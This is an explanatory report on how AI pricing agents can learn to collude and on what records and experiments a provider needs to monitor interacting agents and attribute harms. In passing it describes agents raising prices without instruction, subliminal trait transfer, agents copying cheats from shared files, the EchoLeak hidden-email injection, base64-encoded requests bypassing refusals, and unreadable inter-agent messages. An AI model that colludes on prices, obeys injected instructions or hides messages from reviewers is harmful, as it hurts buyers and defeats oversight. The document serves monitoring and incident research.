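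Repetition can change this. Let the discount factor *δ* be the value today of one unit of next week's profit. Suppose each seller charges the high price until the other undercuts it, and then charges the low price for ever. A seller that never undercuts earns 10 every week, which is worth 10/(1 − *δ*) today. A seller that undercuts earns 12 once and 5 in every later week. Keeping the price high is at least as profitable if

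10/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 12 + 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 10 ≥ 12 − 7*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 2/7, or about 0.29. A company that discounts profits by 10% a year has a weekly discount factor of about 0.998, far above the threshold.

Retaliation can deter undercutting even if it is temporary. Suppose the rival charges the low price for one week and then both sellers return to the high price. The seller that undercut gains 2 now and loses 5 next week, so the threat deters it if 5*δ* is at least 2, which means *δ* must be at least 0.4. Whether retaliation is temporary or permanent, a seller has to remember what its rival charged, but the sellers don't have to communicate. This lack of communication matters legally because competition policy typically targets explicit agreements.

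### Sellers that learned it by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would find such strategies unaided. The programs used Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table of its estimates of the profit from each action in each situation. In the main experiment, the situation *x* was the pair of prices that two sellers had charged in the previous round, and the action *p* was one of 15 prices. Each seller's table therefore had 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

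After each round, the seller updates the cell it has just used:

new *Q*(*x*, *p*) = (1 − *η*) × old *Q*(*x*, *p*) + *η* × [*π* + *δ* × the highest *Q* in situation *x*′]

where *η* is the learning rate, *π* is the profit from the round, and *x*′ is the situation that follows. Take the glove sellers again, with *δ* = 0.95 and *η* = 0.15. Charging the high price for ever is worth 10/0.05 = 200. Suppose a seller's table values undercutting at 190. The seller tries it, earns 12, and lands in a situation that the table values at only 150, because the rival has usually cut its own price at that point. The new value is 0.85 × 190 + 0.15 × (12 + 0.95 × 150), or about 185, so undercutting now looks less attractive.

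Both *π* and *x*′ depend on the rival's price, which comes from a table that is also changing. Mathematicians have proved that a single Q-learner's table converges to the right values in a fixed environment under certain conditions. No such general result exists for several Q-learners, so Calvano and colleagues had to find out by experiment. The sellers began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the prices with the highest values in their tables.

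In the representative setting, the two sellers earned 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make compared with sellers who compete. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the figure was between 70% and 90%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through prices.

To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller cut its price in the next round, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the seller forced to cut its price ended up worse off. The researchers never observed permanent retaliation. They explain that sellers that experiment will sooner or later undercut by accident, and permanent retaliation would then trap both sellers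 at low prices.

Two comparisons support this interpretation. Sellers with no memory of past prices could not retaliate, and they earned only slightly more than they would have under competition. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, the extra profit dropped to 16%, most of which could be due to the limited choice of prices.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations used it or since when, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

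A station might adopt software because its local market is already changing, in which case a later rise in margins would be weak evidence of the software's effect. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters as an instrument, relying only on the part of a station's adoption that its brand's decision could predict. The brand's decision is less likely to depend on local conditions at any one station.

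A 2020 draft of the study by Assad and co-authors found that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted it but rose by 28% when both did, which is an interaction effect in the strict sense. If the software had merely forecast demand better, stations without competitors would probably have gained too.

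The researchers inferred adoption of the software from prices and did not examine the software itself, so their results cannot show whether the programs had learned to retaliate or had failed to discover that a price cut would be profitable.

### Do the sellers retaliate, or just fail to explore?

Economists disagree about whether high prices reflect genuine collusion even when the pricing programs are Q-learners, whose tables anyone can inspect. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) sets out the distinction economists draw between "genuine" collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and "spurious" collusion, in which the programs have merely missed a profitable price cut. It cites work by Abada and Lambin, who attribute results that look like collusion to imperfect exploration.

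Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, provide the most detailed evidence for this objection. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in nearly the same market as Calvano and colleagues and again found high prices, averaging 0.67 on a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price). They also confirmed that a one-round price cut is seldom profitable. They then switched learning off and examined the finished tables.

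In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, a forced price increase led to the same price war as a cut, which is odd for a scheme meant to deter undercutting. The researchers also paired each seller with a program that cooperated until it was undercut and then retaliated for ever. Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers had undercut it. Most important, the best possible plan of price cuts against the usual rival would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and high prices lasted because neither seller ever tried such a plan.

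Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of their sessions, neither seller could do better against the other's final strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think their own results differ because they used a different test. As they read it, the earlier study checked single departures from the usual price, while their own test calculated the best plan over many rounds. The possible gain also depended on training, and fell to 10.4% when they trained five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done.

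The original study offers a partial defence, because it found that after a small forced cut, both sellers lowered their prices further than the cut itself. This is hard to explain if the prices were just drifting back to their resting point. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues answered an earlier criticism by maintaining that sellers that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. The newer calculation is a more demanding test, though, and it seems to show that retaliation deters simple price cuts but not well-planned ones. A hospital that buys the gloves pays the same high price whether or not the collusion is genuine.

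### The objection that learning takes too long

At medium settings, Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that a million rounds would take 114 years in a real market where prices changed every hour.

Even when pricing programs learn slowly, prices can rise early. In the original experiment, they began to rise long before the programs settled on a strategy. A company could also train its program in a simulation first, although the program would then learn to coordinate with a simulated rival rather than the real one. Q-learning is slow because it updates one cell of a table at a time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* shows that more advanced programs can learn collusive prices much faster, at least in some runs. Slow learning can also prolong high prices. *Memoryless Algorithmic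 Collusion* (2024) finds that high prices among sellers without memory must eventually collapse, but that the collapse can take a long time.

Language models don't need most of this training because they can already follow instructions in many kinds of market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes this as the motive for experiments by Fish and colleagues, who present them as the first with language-model sellers. The sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude, and seemingly innocent changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went.

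Later work extends the result. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models and found prices above the competitive level in markets with two and three sellers. This held even for the model whose written reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which companies run by language models with lasting memory divided markets among themselves without communicating.

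These experiments address the objection about time better than the one about realism. Most studies of pricing programs use identical or nearly identical sellers, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes, while real companies differ in their models, private instructions, information and update schedules. Differences between sellers do not necessarily prevent collusion. When Calvano and colleagues set one Q-learning seller's costs at a quarter of the other's, the sellers still made 71% of the possible extra profit. But both sellers used the same learning method, and the researchers list the variety of real programs as an open question.

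### Learning from another system's output

Systems can also change one another through training data, even if they never negotiate with each other. If the hospital's provider trained its next model on customers' conversations, wholesalers' agents would have written about half of the text. The model could pick up those agents' phrases and bargaining habits by imitation.

Theoretical results offer limited reassurance about this kind of repeated training. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey of the field, reports a proof that a generative model retrained partly on its own output will stabilize if that output is a small enough share of the data. The proof covers one model and its own output, and the hospital's provider may not know what share of its data came from other systems.

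In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up, in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers, which never mention cats, and the student sometimes shows a preference for cats as well. A provider that searched the training data for an unwanted trait passed on in this way would not find it.

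Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student came from different base models, the general models from which developers make specialised versions. A wholesaler's agent built on one company's model would therefore be unlikely to pass on a hidden trait to a hospital's agent built on another's. But many products share a base model, and their providers may not know it.

The training method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that reduces computation by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI does not disclose the training method. They also found it in a small open model. If the LoRA explanation is right, hidden traits are less of a risk for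 a provider that retrains all of a model's weights. The provider would still have to monitor for habits that the model copies from the visible content of its training text.

### What a monitor has to treat as changing

Comparing the old and new versions of an agent on the same tasks becomes unreliable when the counterpart learns. The wholesaler's current agent has adapted to the hospital's current agent and may never have dealt with the old version, so the test may pair two agents that have never interacted. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers that had trained with different partners, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, although no seller's table had changed. The provider of the hospital's agent might attribute such a change to the update when the new pairing caused it.

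The monitor therefore has to track the combined state of both agents, and to assume that the counterpart may have changed since the last deal even if its version number has not. It also has to track how the agents learn and how many there are, because a move from weekly to nightly retraining, or the arrival of a ninth learner in a market that was stable with eight, can destabilise prices before any single agent looks different. It has to record the sources of training data as well, because the provider's agent can learn a counterpart's behaviour from that data months later.

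Two sellers that have settled on a high price show no drift, and separating them may not end the problem. When Calvano and colleagues gave their sellers new partners and let them keep learning, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, but then rose again quickly. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs needed, with extra profit only somewhat lower than before.

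## What a monitor would have to record

To track the combined state of two agents, a provider needs a record of each negotiation that it can still interpret months later. The hospital's invoice for the €4.60 gloves gives the price, date and supplier, and a chat log would add the messages. Neither records which version of each agent took part or what was in its memory at the time.

### A record of one glove order

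The table shows a fuller record, with invented entries for that Tuesday's order. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

| Question | What to record | Entry for the glove order |
|---|---|---|
| Who was the counterpart? | Agent and instance identifier, provider, deployer | Sales agent, instance W-31; its provider's name; the wholesaler; valid signature |
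| What state was the hospital's agent in? | Checkpoint, memory, tools, instructions, settings | Checkpoint of 3 March; memory snapshot 212, with a note that quick acceptance brings early delivery; tool list 14; instructions 6 |
| What state was the counterpart in? | The same, as far as its provider discloses it | Version 5.2 (a week earlier, 5.1); hash of its memory; instructions secret |
| What passed between them, and what else did they read? | Messages in order, files, web pages, prices | 09:01: two other wholesalers' websites show €4.05 and €4.10. 09:02: request for 200 boxes; offer at €4.60. 09:03: acceptance |
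| What authority did each have? | Spending limits, permissions, approvals | Buyer: orders up to €1,000 without approval. Seller: may conclude sales; discount limit secret |
| What happened afterwards? | Delivery, payment, ratings, complaints | Delivery a day early; €920 paid; staff rating 5 out of 5 |
| Which data entered learning? | Notes, ratings and transcripts that either side reused | New note: "accept this wholesaler's first offer"; transcript set aside for April's training run; seller's use unknown |

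The other wholesalers' prices make a general rise in the cost of gloves unlikely. The hospital's agent accepted within a minute, and its memory contained a reason to do so. The seller's agent had a new version number. Both agents had therefore changed, and the provider can start working out from these records how much each change mattered.

The provider can use the entries about authority to tell whether an agent exceeded its limits or the hospital set generous ones. The entries about learning let the provider trace a behavior to its source, as Shao and colleagues did with their service agent's refunds.

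The two states also have to belong to the same moment. Rao and colleagues cite research on why this is difficult. Messages take time to travel, so nobody can record the states of all the agents in a large system at one instant. A practical solution is to stamp each message with the sender's state. The offer of €4.60 would then arrive with the version and memory hash that the seller's agent had when it made the offer.

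### When the version or the memory is missing

Suppose the record lacked the seller's version number. The hospital's provider would see a higher price and a new note in its own agent's memory, and would probably blame the note because it could see no other change. It also couldn't compare its customers by the seller's version. If prices had risen for all its customers who dealt with version 5.2 and for none who still dealt with 5.1, the new version would be the more likely cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends including the exact version in every incident report so that investigators can group incidents that involve the same system.

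A provider can also lose track of its own versions. If it releases a checkpoint every few hours, as Cursor does, the date of an order does not show which checkpoint was in use.

A missing memory snapshot is a more serious gap, because the agent keeps rewriting its memory. If the provider reruns the order with today's agent, it tests today's memory. Suppose the agent has added or deleted ten notes since that Tuesday and nobody knows when. Its memory at the time of the order could then have held any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of those notes. If the text of all ten survived, the provider could use a hash of the original memory to identify the right combination, by hashing each one and looking for the match. If the agent has overwritten even one of the notes, the provider cannot recover it from the hash.

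A log of everything the model read fills only part of this gap. It contains the notes that the agent looked up before it accepted the offer, but not the stored notes it left unread. In a rerun, the agent may by chance act differently and look up a note that the log does not contain.

### Identifying the counterpart

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose giving an identifier to each agent instance, which is a model together with the memory, tools and history it has for one user. Two hospitals' copies of the purchasing agent would have different identifiers. An identifier could also link to a person or company responsible for the agent, and to certificates showing, for example, which tools it can use. The name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it if someone needed redress.

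Existing credentials only partly meet this need. A website may give an agent an OAuth token, a digital pass for that one service. A monitor cannot use the token to link the agent's dealings with one wholesaler to its dealings with another, or to link a helper agent to the agent that created it. An internet address is no better, since it may change and several users may share it.

An agent's identifier stays the same while the agent learns, so each record must also note the agent's state at the time. Certificates can also go out of date as the agent changes, and Chan and colleagues leave open when to revoke them. They cite the precedent of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not carry out the checks it advertised. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

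Progress since then has been slow. In March 2026, Rao and colleagues wrote that the use of agent identifiers was not yet standardised or mature. Nugteren writes that providers still have no way to reconstruct which agents took part in an interaction, and recommends identifiers that other systems and investigators can verify.

### What the protocols log

Agent2Agent (A2A), one of two open protocols that let products from different companies work together, carries tasks and messages between agents. Google introduced it in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis. An agent finds another by its "agent card", a short public description, then sends it a task and receives the result. Version 1.0 defines identifiers and states for tasks. A company can reconstruct much of the sequence of events from these, but it has to arrange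 to save them itself. The specification defines no tamper-evident record of an incident, as Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi (2026) note in *A2A-ForensicTrace*. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists "Timestamp" and "Traceability" only among A2A's example extensions.

A2A also leaves out the counterpart's state by design. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) explains that agents work together over A2A without exposing their memory or logic. This protects trade secrets, and companies might not connect their agents otherwise. The card does include a version, but in Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a trimmed form of the card, it is a single text field beside the agent's name, description, interfaces and skills. A provider could truthfully put "5.2" on every customer's card even if the agents' memories had diverged widely.

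The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, such as the hospital's stock database. Its July 2026 version removed the session identifier that linked a series of requests. According to the change list from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, the software on each side "SHOULD" identify itself in every exchange, a term that standards use for a recommendation rather than a requirement. A tool's server may send log messages only when a request calls for them, and the project advises against using MCP's built-in logging in new products.

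In its place, the project recommends OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It records each operation as a "span", with its own identifier and that of the operation that started it. MCP now also fixes the names of the fields that pass these identifiers along. According to the Model Context Protocol project, a single trace can follow a request from the user's application to a tool and on to whatever the tool calls next. For the glove order, the trace could link the stock check, the request for a quote and the payment. It would stop at the wholesaler unless the wholesaler's software passed the identifiers on and the wholesaler kept its own spans.

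Researchers have proposed fuller logs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a template for A2A that covers the caller, the agent called, the permissions, the outcome and the span that started the task. *SMCP* (2026), a proposed secure version of MCP, also records the end user and the chain of delegation, which matters if the hospital's agent hands the bargaining to a helper. But the A2A template has no field for either agent's version or memory, so a company that followed it exactly would know which agent sold the gloves but not what state that agent was in.

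### Working back from an incident

Ezell and colleagues ask what an investigator would need to find the cause of an incident. They sort causes into system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as a faulty tool or a misleading web page; and cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks, misunderstands, misjudges or mishandles something. In their scheme, change logs help to identify system factors, and saved web pages help to identify contextual ones. The model's written reasoning is relevant to all three, although it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

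They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. An outsider can tell from public information that the software around the model failed to filter the email, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. The two faults may need different repairs. To find out which occurred, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change log of Copilot's defences.

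The framework covers one agent and its surroundings, but it calls for developers to record details of a tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. When the tool is another company's agent, the equivalent is that agent's memory, which the developer cannot see.

### What an outsider can see

Some information about agents is public. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents. The data cover November 2024 to February 2026 and include download figures for 3,854 of the servers. Over that time, the share of downloads that went to tools that act on the world, for example by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% to 65%. The number of servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

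A regulator can use such figures to see where agents are gaining new powers before any incident occurs. Stein's work was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities. But the figures could not supply any entry in the record of the glove order. Stein counted downloads rather than uses, had no data on companies' private tools, and did not track how individual servers changed. By the end, half of all downloads were of general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, and a regulator can tell little from such a tool's name about what an agent did with it. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start to build their own tools as they need them.

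### Influence without messages

Agents can also influence one another through a browser or a shared file, without exchanging messages. In Vaid's experiments, agents picked up cheats from a file of their teammates' earlier work. A log of direct messages would have missed this.

For these channels, the provider has to record what its agent read and wrote. With a shared file, that means each version and who changed it. With a website, it means a copy of the page as the agent received it, because the owner may change the page later. In a market, it means the prices the agent saw before it set its own. The counterpart entry may then list the sellers without showing which ones use software to set their prices.

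Even a good record may cover only half of a feedback loop. Suppose the wholesaler's agent raises its listed price when many visitors view the page, and purchasing agents check the page more often when the price changes. The price will climb even though the agents never message each other. The hospital's provider has a record of the prices and the wholesaler has a record of the visits, so someone has to combine the two to see the loop.

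Labels on what agents write would help, but Chan and colleagues point out that people can strip identifying data from a file and sometimes remove a watermark. They also suggest "agent channels", separate ways for agents to access online services, which could require an identifier there. An agent that can use the ordinary website might never use the agent channel unless the channel were faster or had fewer restrictions.

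Each transcript used for training should also be labelled with the number of the interaction record it came from, so that the provider can later find out which counterparts' words a checkpoint was trained on.

### Storage and sampling

If a provider's customers run 100,000 tasks a day and each task's full log takes one megabyte, a year's logs take about 37 terabytes, which a company of that size can easily afford to store. Copying a ten-megabyte memory before every task would take ten times as much space. Saving one full copy per customer each week, plus five kilobytes of changes per task, would take less than half a terabyte a year for 500 customers. Model checkpoints are harder to compress this way. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes 200 gigabytes, so keeping all 1,752 checkpoints from a year of five-hourly releases takes about 350 terabytes.

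Sampling cuts the cost further, but two companies that sample independently will rarely keep records of the same interaction. If the hospital's provider and the wholesaler's provider each keep a random 1% of their records, both sides of an interaction will be kept in only one case in 10,000. The providers can keep matching records by basing the choice on an identifier they share. For instance, each could apply the same hash function to the task identifier and keep the record if the result falls in the lowest 1% of possible values.

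A random 1% sample will miss most rare harms, so the provider should also keep every record that meets some trigger, such as a price 10% above last month's. The provider still needs the random sample so that investigators can compare the triggered records with normal ones.

### Personal data and trade secrets

The purchasing agent's log contains little about anyone's private life, but the log of an agent that screens job applicants contains their letters and perhaps details of their health or family circumstances. Rao and colleagues note that removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of an agent's activities can identify its user. They add that the law may forbid a company to share logs that contain personal data unless the people concerned consent.

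Developers therefore limit how long they keep such data. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. If the hospital had opted out, it would have to keep the record itself or have none.

Thirty days is too short a retention period for harms that surface slowly, such as those from a hidden security hole. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that the company extends when an investigation requires it, with longer periods for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases. A provider could also set different periods for different records, subject to any legal minimum, such as the one the AI Act sets for high-risk systems. It might keep full contents and memory snapshots for 30 days, sampled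 and triggered records for two years, and version numbers, hashes and outcomes for as long as the product is on sale. After three months, the provider would still know which versions had taken part in an ordinary interaction, but could no longer rerun it.

Hashes can also help protect trade secrets. The wholesaler's provider can supply a hash of its agent's memory and instructions with each offer without revealing the contents. An authority can later demand the contents and check them against the hash, but only if the provider has kept them. The provider also needs to add a random secret to the data before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone with the hash could work out a short instruction, such as a minimum price, by hashing all the likely ones and comparing the results.

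### Forged records and unreadable messages

A counterpart can lie about who it is. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, calls an unsigned agent card "a suggestion." Signatures help, but anyone who steals the signing key can use its owner's identity. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes keeping the key in a protected part of the operating system, so that an attacker who takes over an agent's model or memory cannot forge entries dated before the break-in.

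Alshammari and colleagues make later changes to a record detectable by hashing each entry and each link between entries, combining the hashes into one, and signing the result. Altering, adding or removing an entry changes the combined hash. They tested the method on 240 A2A exchanges, half of which contained a planted irregularity, such as a card that closely resembled a trusted agent's but came from a different publisher. Their software found all 120 irregularities and raised no false alarms, typically in under two milliseconds. However, they had written a rule for each type of irregularity in advance, so the result doesn't show how well the software would handle an unfamiliar type. The method also cannot detect an event that nobody recorded or a false version number that the provider signed.

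Some messages between agents mean nothing to a human reader. Ezell and colleagues mention that some models have complied with malicious requests they would normally refuse when the requests were in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. A reviewer can decode base64, but agents could also exchange lists of numbers that nobody knows how to decode. The experiments on subliminal learning showed that even numbers that look harmless can change the behavior of a model trained on them. A provider should therefore save the exact message, not just a summary, and the state of the agent that received it. It can then give the message to a copy of that agent and see what the copy does.

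## How to tell whether interaction caused a harm

To tell whether the €4.60 came from the hospital's agent, from the wholesaler's agent or from the two together, the provider has to compare what happened with what would have happened if one or both agents had been different. Giving the wholesaler's message to a copy of the hospital's agent only shows how that copy reacts.

### The interaction contrast

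Suppose two things have changed since the spring. The hospital's agent has gained its note about accepting quickly (change A), and the wholesaler's agent has moved from version 5.1 to 5.2 (change B). Let *p* be the share of orders that end in a harm, such as a price far above what other wholesalers charge. The interaction contrast is

*I* = *p*(A and B) − *p*(A only) − *p*(B only) + *p*(neither)

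The figures in this table are invented.

| Hospital's agent | Wholesaler's agent | Harms per 10,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | Version 5.1 | 2 |
| With the note | Version 5.1 | 3 |
| Without the note | Version 5.2 | 4 |
| With the note | Version 5.2 | 30 |

The contrast is 30 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 25. Two harms happen with neither change in place. The note alone adds one and the new version alone adds two, so the provider would expect five harms with both in place if the changes did not interact. The other 25 of the 30 harms appear only when the two changes are combined.

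The provider has to decide what "neither" means before it calculates anything. Here it means the two older agents. It could also mean a human buyer and a human seller, but that would answer a different question. The provider also has to choose between differences and ratios, which can give different results. Suppose the rate is 2 with neither change, 4 with one, 6 with the other and 12 with both. The contrast is 4, so there is an interaction when measured by differences. But one change doubles the rate, the other triples it, and both together multiply it by six, so there is no interaction when measured by ratios. Differences suit monitoring better because they count the extra orders that go wrong.

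Each of the four rates also has some chance error. With 10,000 orders in each row, the contrast of 25 has a 95% margin of about 12 either way, so the interaction is clear. If the joint rate were 10 instead of 30, the contrast would be 5 with a margin of about 9, so it could be due to chance. The provider would need about 60,000 orders in each row to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction that small.

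### Too few harms, too many versions

Ordinary records rarely fill all four rows. If every wholesaler switches to version 5.2 on the same Monday night, nobody observes the note with both 5.1 and 5.2 in the same week. If all the hospitals' agents write similar notes, the rows without the note are empty too.

A row with data but no harms is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. After *n* independent orders without a harm, the upper 95% bound on the harm rate is about 3/*n*, by the same calculation that gave 30,000 patients for a side effect affecting one person in 10,000. After 1,000 harmless orders, the bound is about 30 in 10,000, which is the rate of the harmful combination in the table.

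If a provider has 10 versions of its own agent in use, and they deal with 20 counterparts that each go through 50 versions, there are 10 × 20 × 50 = 10,000 cells. A million orders, spread evenly, would put 100 in each cell, and a cell with no harms would still have an upper bound of 3% on its harm rate. Lowering every bound to one in 10,000 would take 300 million orders, also spread evenly. Real orders cluster in a few popular combinations, and most of the versions would be out of use before the remaining cells filled.

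The provider can pool results from similar counterparts. If it sorts the counterparts' 1,000 versions into five families, perhaps by the underlying language model, it has 50 cells with 20,000 orders each. A cell with no observed harm then has an upper bound of 1.5 harms in 10,000 orders. This assumes that the members of a family behave alike in the ways that matter. One bad version among the 200 in a family would hardly change the average, as can also happen when a provider pools its customers' results.

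A compromise is to let each cell borrow from its family only as much as it needs. One simple estimate is

(harms in the cell + *m* × family rate) / (orders in the cell + *m*)

where *m* sets how strongly the family counts. Take *m* = 1,000 and a family rate of 2 per 10,000. One harm in 100 orders then gives an estimate of about 11 per 10,000, well below the raw figure of 100. With 100 harms in 10,000 orders the estimate is 91, because the cell now has enough evidence of its own. A rare version with few orders will still look much like its relatives, whether or not it is.

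### When similar agents behave alike

More data would not show whether agents learned a habit from another agent or from the similar people they serve. Suppose the agents of a dozen hospitals that use the same wholesaler all begin to accept offers quickly. They may have learned this from the wholesaler's agent. Or they may all serve small hospitals with little storage, where staff reward quick acceptance by giving high ratings to early deliveries, and these hospitals may share a wholesaler only because small hospitals happen to prefer it.

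Researchers who study how habits spread among people know this problem well. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, from the shared surroundings of people who already have ties. In its example of homophily, two students become friends because both were recently injured, and the injuries also change their weight. An observer who saw only the friendship and the weights might conclude that one friend had influenced the other.

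Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that without strong assumptions, data on who is tied to whom and how each person behaves cannot separate influence from similarity. They also show that a stronger statistical link in one direction does not establish influence. If agent X reads agent Y's files but Y never reads X's, such an asymmetry can arise even when neither agent influences the other.

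The effects of interaction may be harder to identify among AI agents than among students, since many agents share a language model and will react to the same event in nearly the same way. But a provider, unlike a sociologist, can copy an agent, erase its memory, and choose whom it deals with. Random placement of agents in Vaid's networks, for example, made it possible to attribute the spread of cheating to exposure.

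### Experiments on live orders

The most direct remedy is to randomize the pairing. Suppose each provider uses its agent's new state for a random 10% of orders, independently of the other. Both new states then occur together in 1% of orders, each occurs alone in 9%, and neither occurs in 81%. A million orders would give 10,000 for the rarest combination, enough for the contrast of 25. Because the assignment is random, small hospitals are about equally common in every row.

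The experiment assumes that an order in one row does not affect orders in another, but this may not hold when agents learn. A wholesaler's agent that meets a hasty buyer on Monday may hold out against a patient one on Tuesday. The providers can reduce the problem by assigning each hospital-wholesaler pair to one row for several weeks and keeping separate memories for each pair. This makes the sample much smaller, because a million orders may come from only a few hundred pairs. The experiment also requires two companies to agree to it. The hospital's provider can randomise its own agent's state alone, but this shows only whether the note matters against the current version of the seller's agent.

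Staggered updates can serve as a natural experiment without such an agreement. Suppose half the wholesalers receive version 5.2 in March and half in April. During March, hospitals whose agents have the note pay 58 cents more at updated wholesalers and 3 cents more at the others. Hospitals without the note pay 13 cents more at updated wholesalers and 3 cents more at the others. Subtracting the 3 cents removes any general rise in glove prices, so the update raises the price by 55 cents with the note and 10 cents without it. The interaction accounts for the 45-cent difference.

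The calculation assumes that prices at the two groups of wholesalers would have moved in parallel without the update. That assumption would be wrong if the seller's provider had sent 5.2 first to wholesalers that were already raising prices. The calculation also assumes that hospitals with the note are comparable to those without it, and it requires a date for each change, including each note an agent writes for itself.

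### Replaying the order

A replay exposes no customer to the suspected harm. The provider restores both agents to the states they were in on Tuesday morning, runs the negotiation many times in each of the four combinations, and compares the average prices. Suppose the average is €4.00 with neither change, €4.05 with the note alone, €4.10 with the new version alone, and €4.60 with both. The same formula gives 4.60 − 4.05 − 4.10 + 4.00 = 0.45. Of the 60-cent rise, 5 cents come from the note, 10 from the new version, and 45 from their combination.

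But the hospital's provider does not have the wholesaler's agent. The wholesaler's provider could run its half of the replay on a saved copy of that agent and exchange only messages with the hospital's provider. Otherwise, the hospital's provider can substitute another seller's agent or a simulated one. If the hospital's agent overpays every substitute too, the wholesaler's agent is not needed to explain the price. If the overpayment disappears with every substitute, something about the wholesaler's agent was probably necessary for it, as long as the substitutes resemble that agent in other ways. A script that repeats the recorded offers is a weaker substitute because it cannot answer a new message.

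Restoring an agent exactly is harder than loading a file. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists what a faithful replay needs:

- The task, the starting point, the code and the settings stay fixed.
- The software around the models always does the same thing with the same input.
- The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the agents' state.
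- The replay returns a recorded result only after checking that the request matches the original in content and position.

The replay uses the model's recorded answers up to the point where the investigator changes something. After that, the model generates new answers, which may vary randomly. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that the output of models running on a provider's servers can vary even when the user turns randomness off, partly because the arithmetic depends on how many requests the server handles at once. Shah therefore proposes reporting how often the replayed agent chooses the same action as the original.

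*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) observes that Shah gives no figure for this match, and recommends that investigators set the required rate before they begin. It also describes an earlier experiment that re-created an agent's situation at 590 points. The experimenters checked that they had followed the same procedure each time, but not that they had reached the same state. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes that averaging more runs cannot in general remove a systematic shift, such as one caused by a wrong state. If the replay used this week's competing prices instead of that Tuesday's, a thousand runs would give a precise estimate of how the agent behaves under the wrong prices.

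Chance can also make a useless repair look successful, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try. To control for this, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restore the situation before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with a proposed correction, and let the agent finish five times. They then do the same with the original action as a placebo, and count only the difference in success rates as evidence for the correction.

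### Naming the agent at fault

Replays take time, so developers would like a language model to identify the responsible agent from the log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested this on failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step where the decisive mistake occurred. The human experts who labelled the logs needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion, according to Nugteren, and marked 15 to 30% of cases as uncertain.

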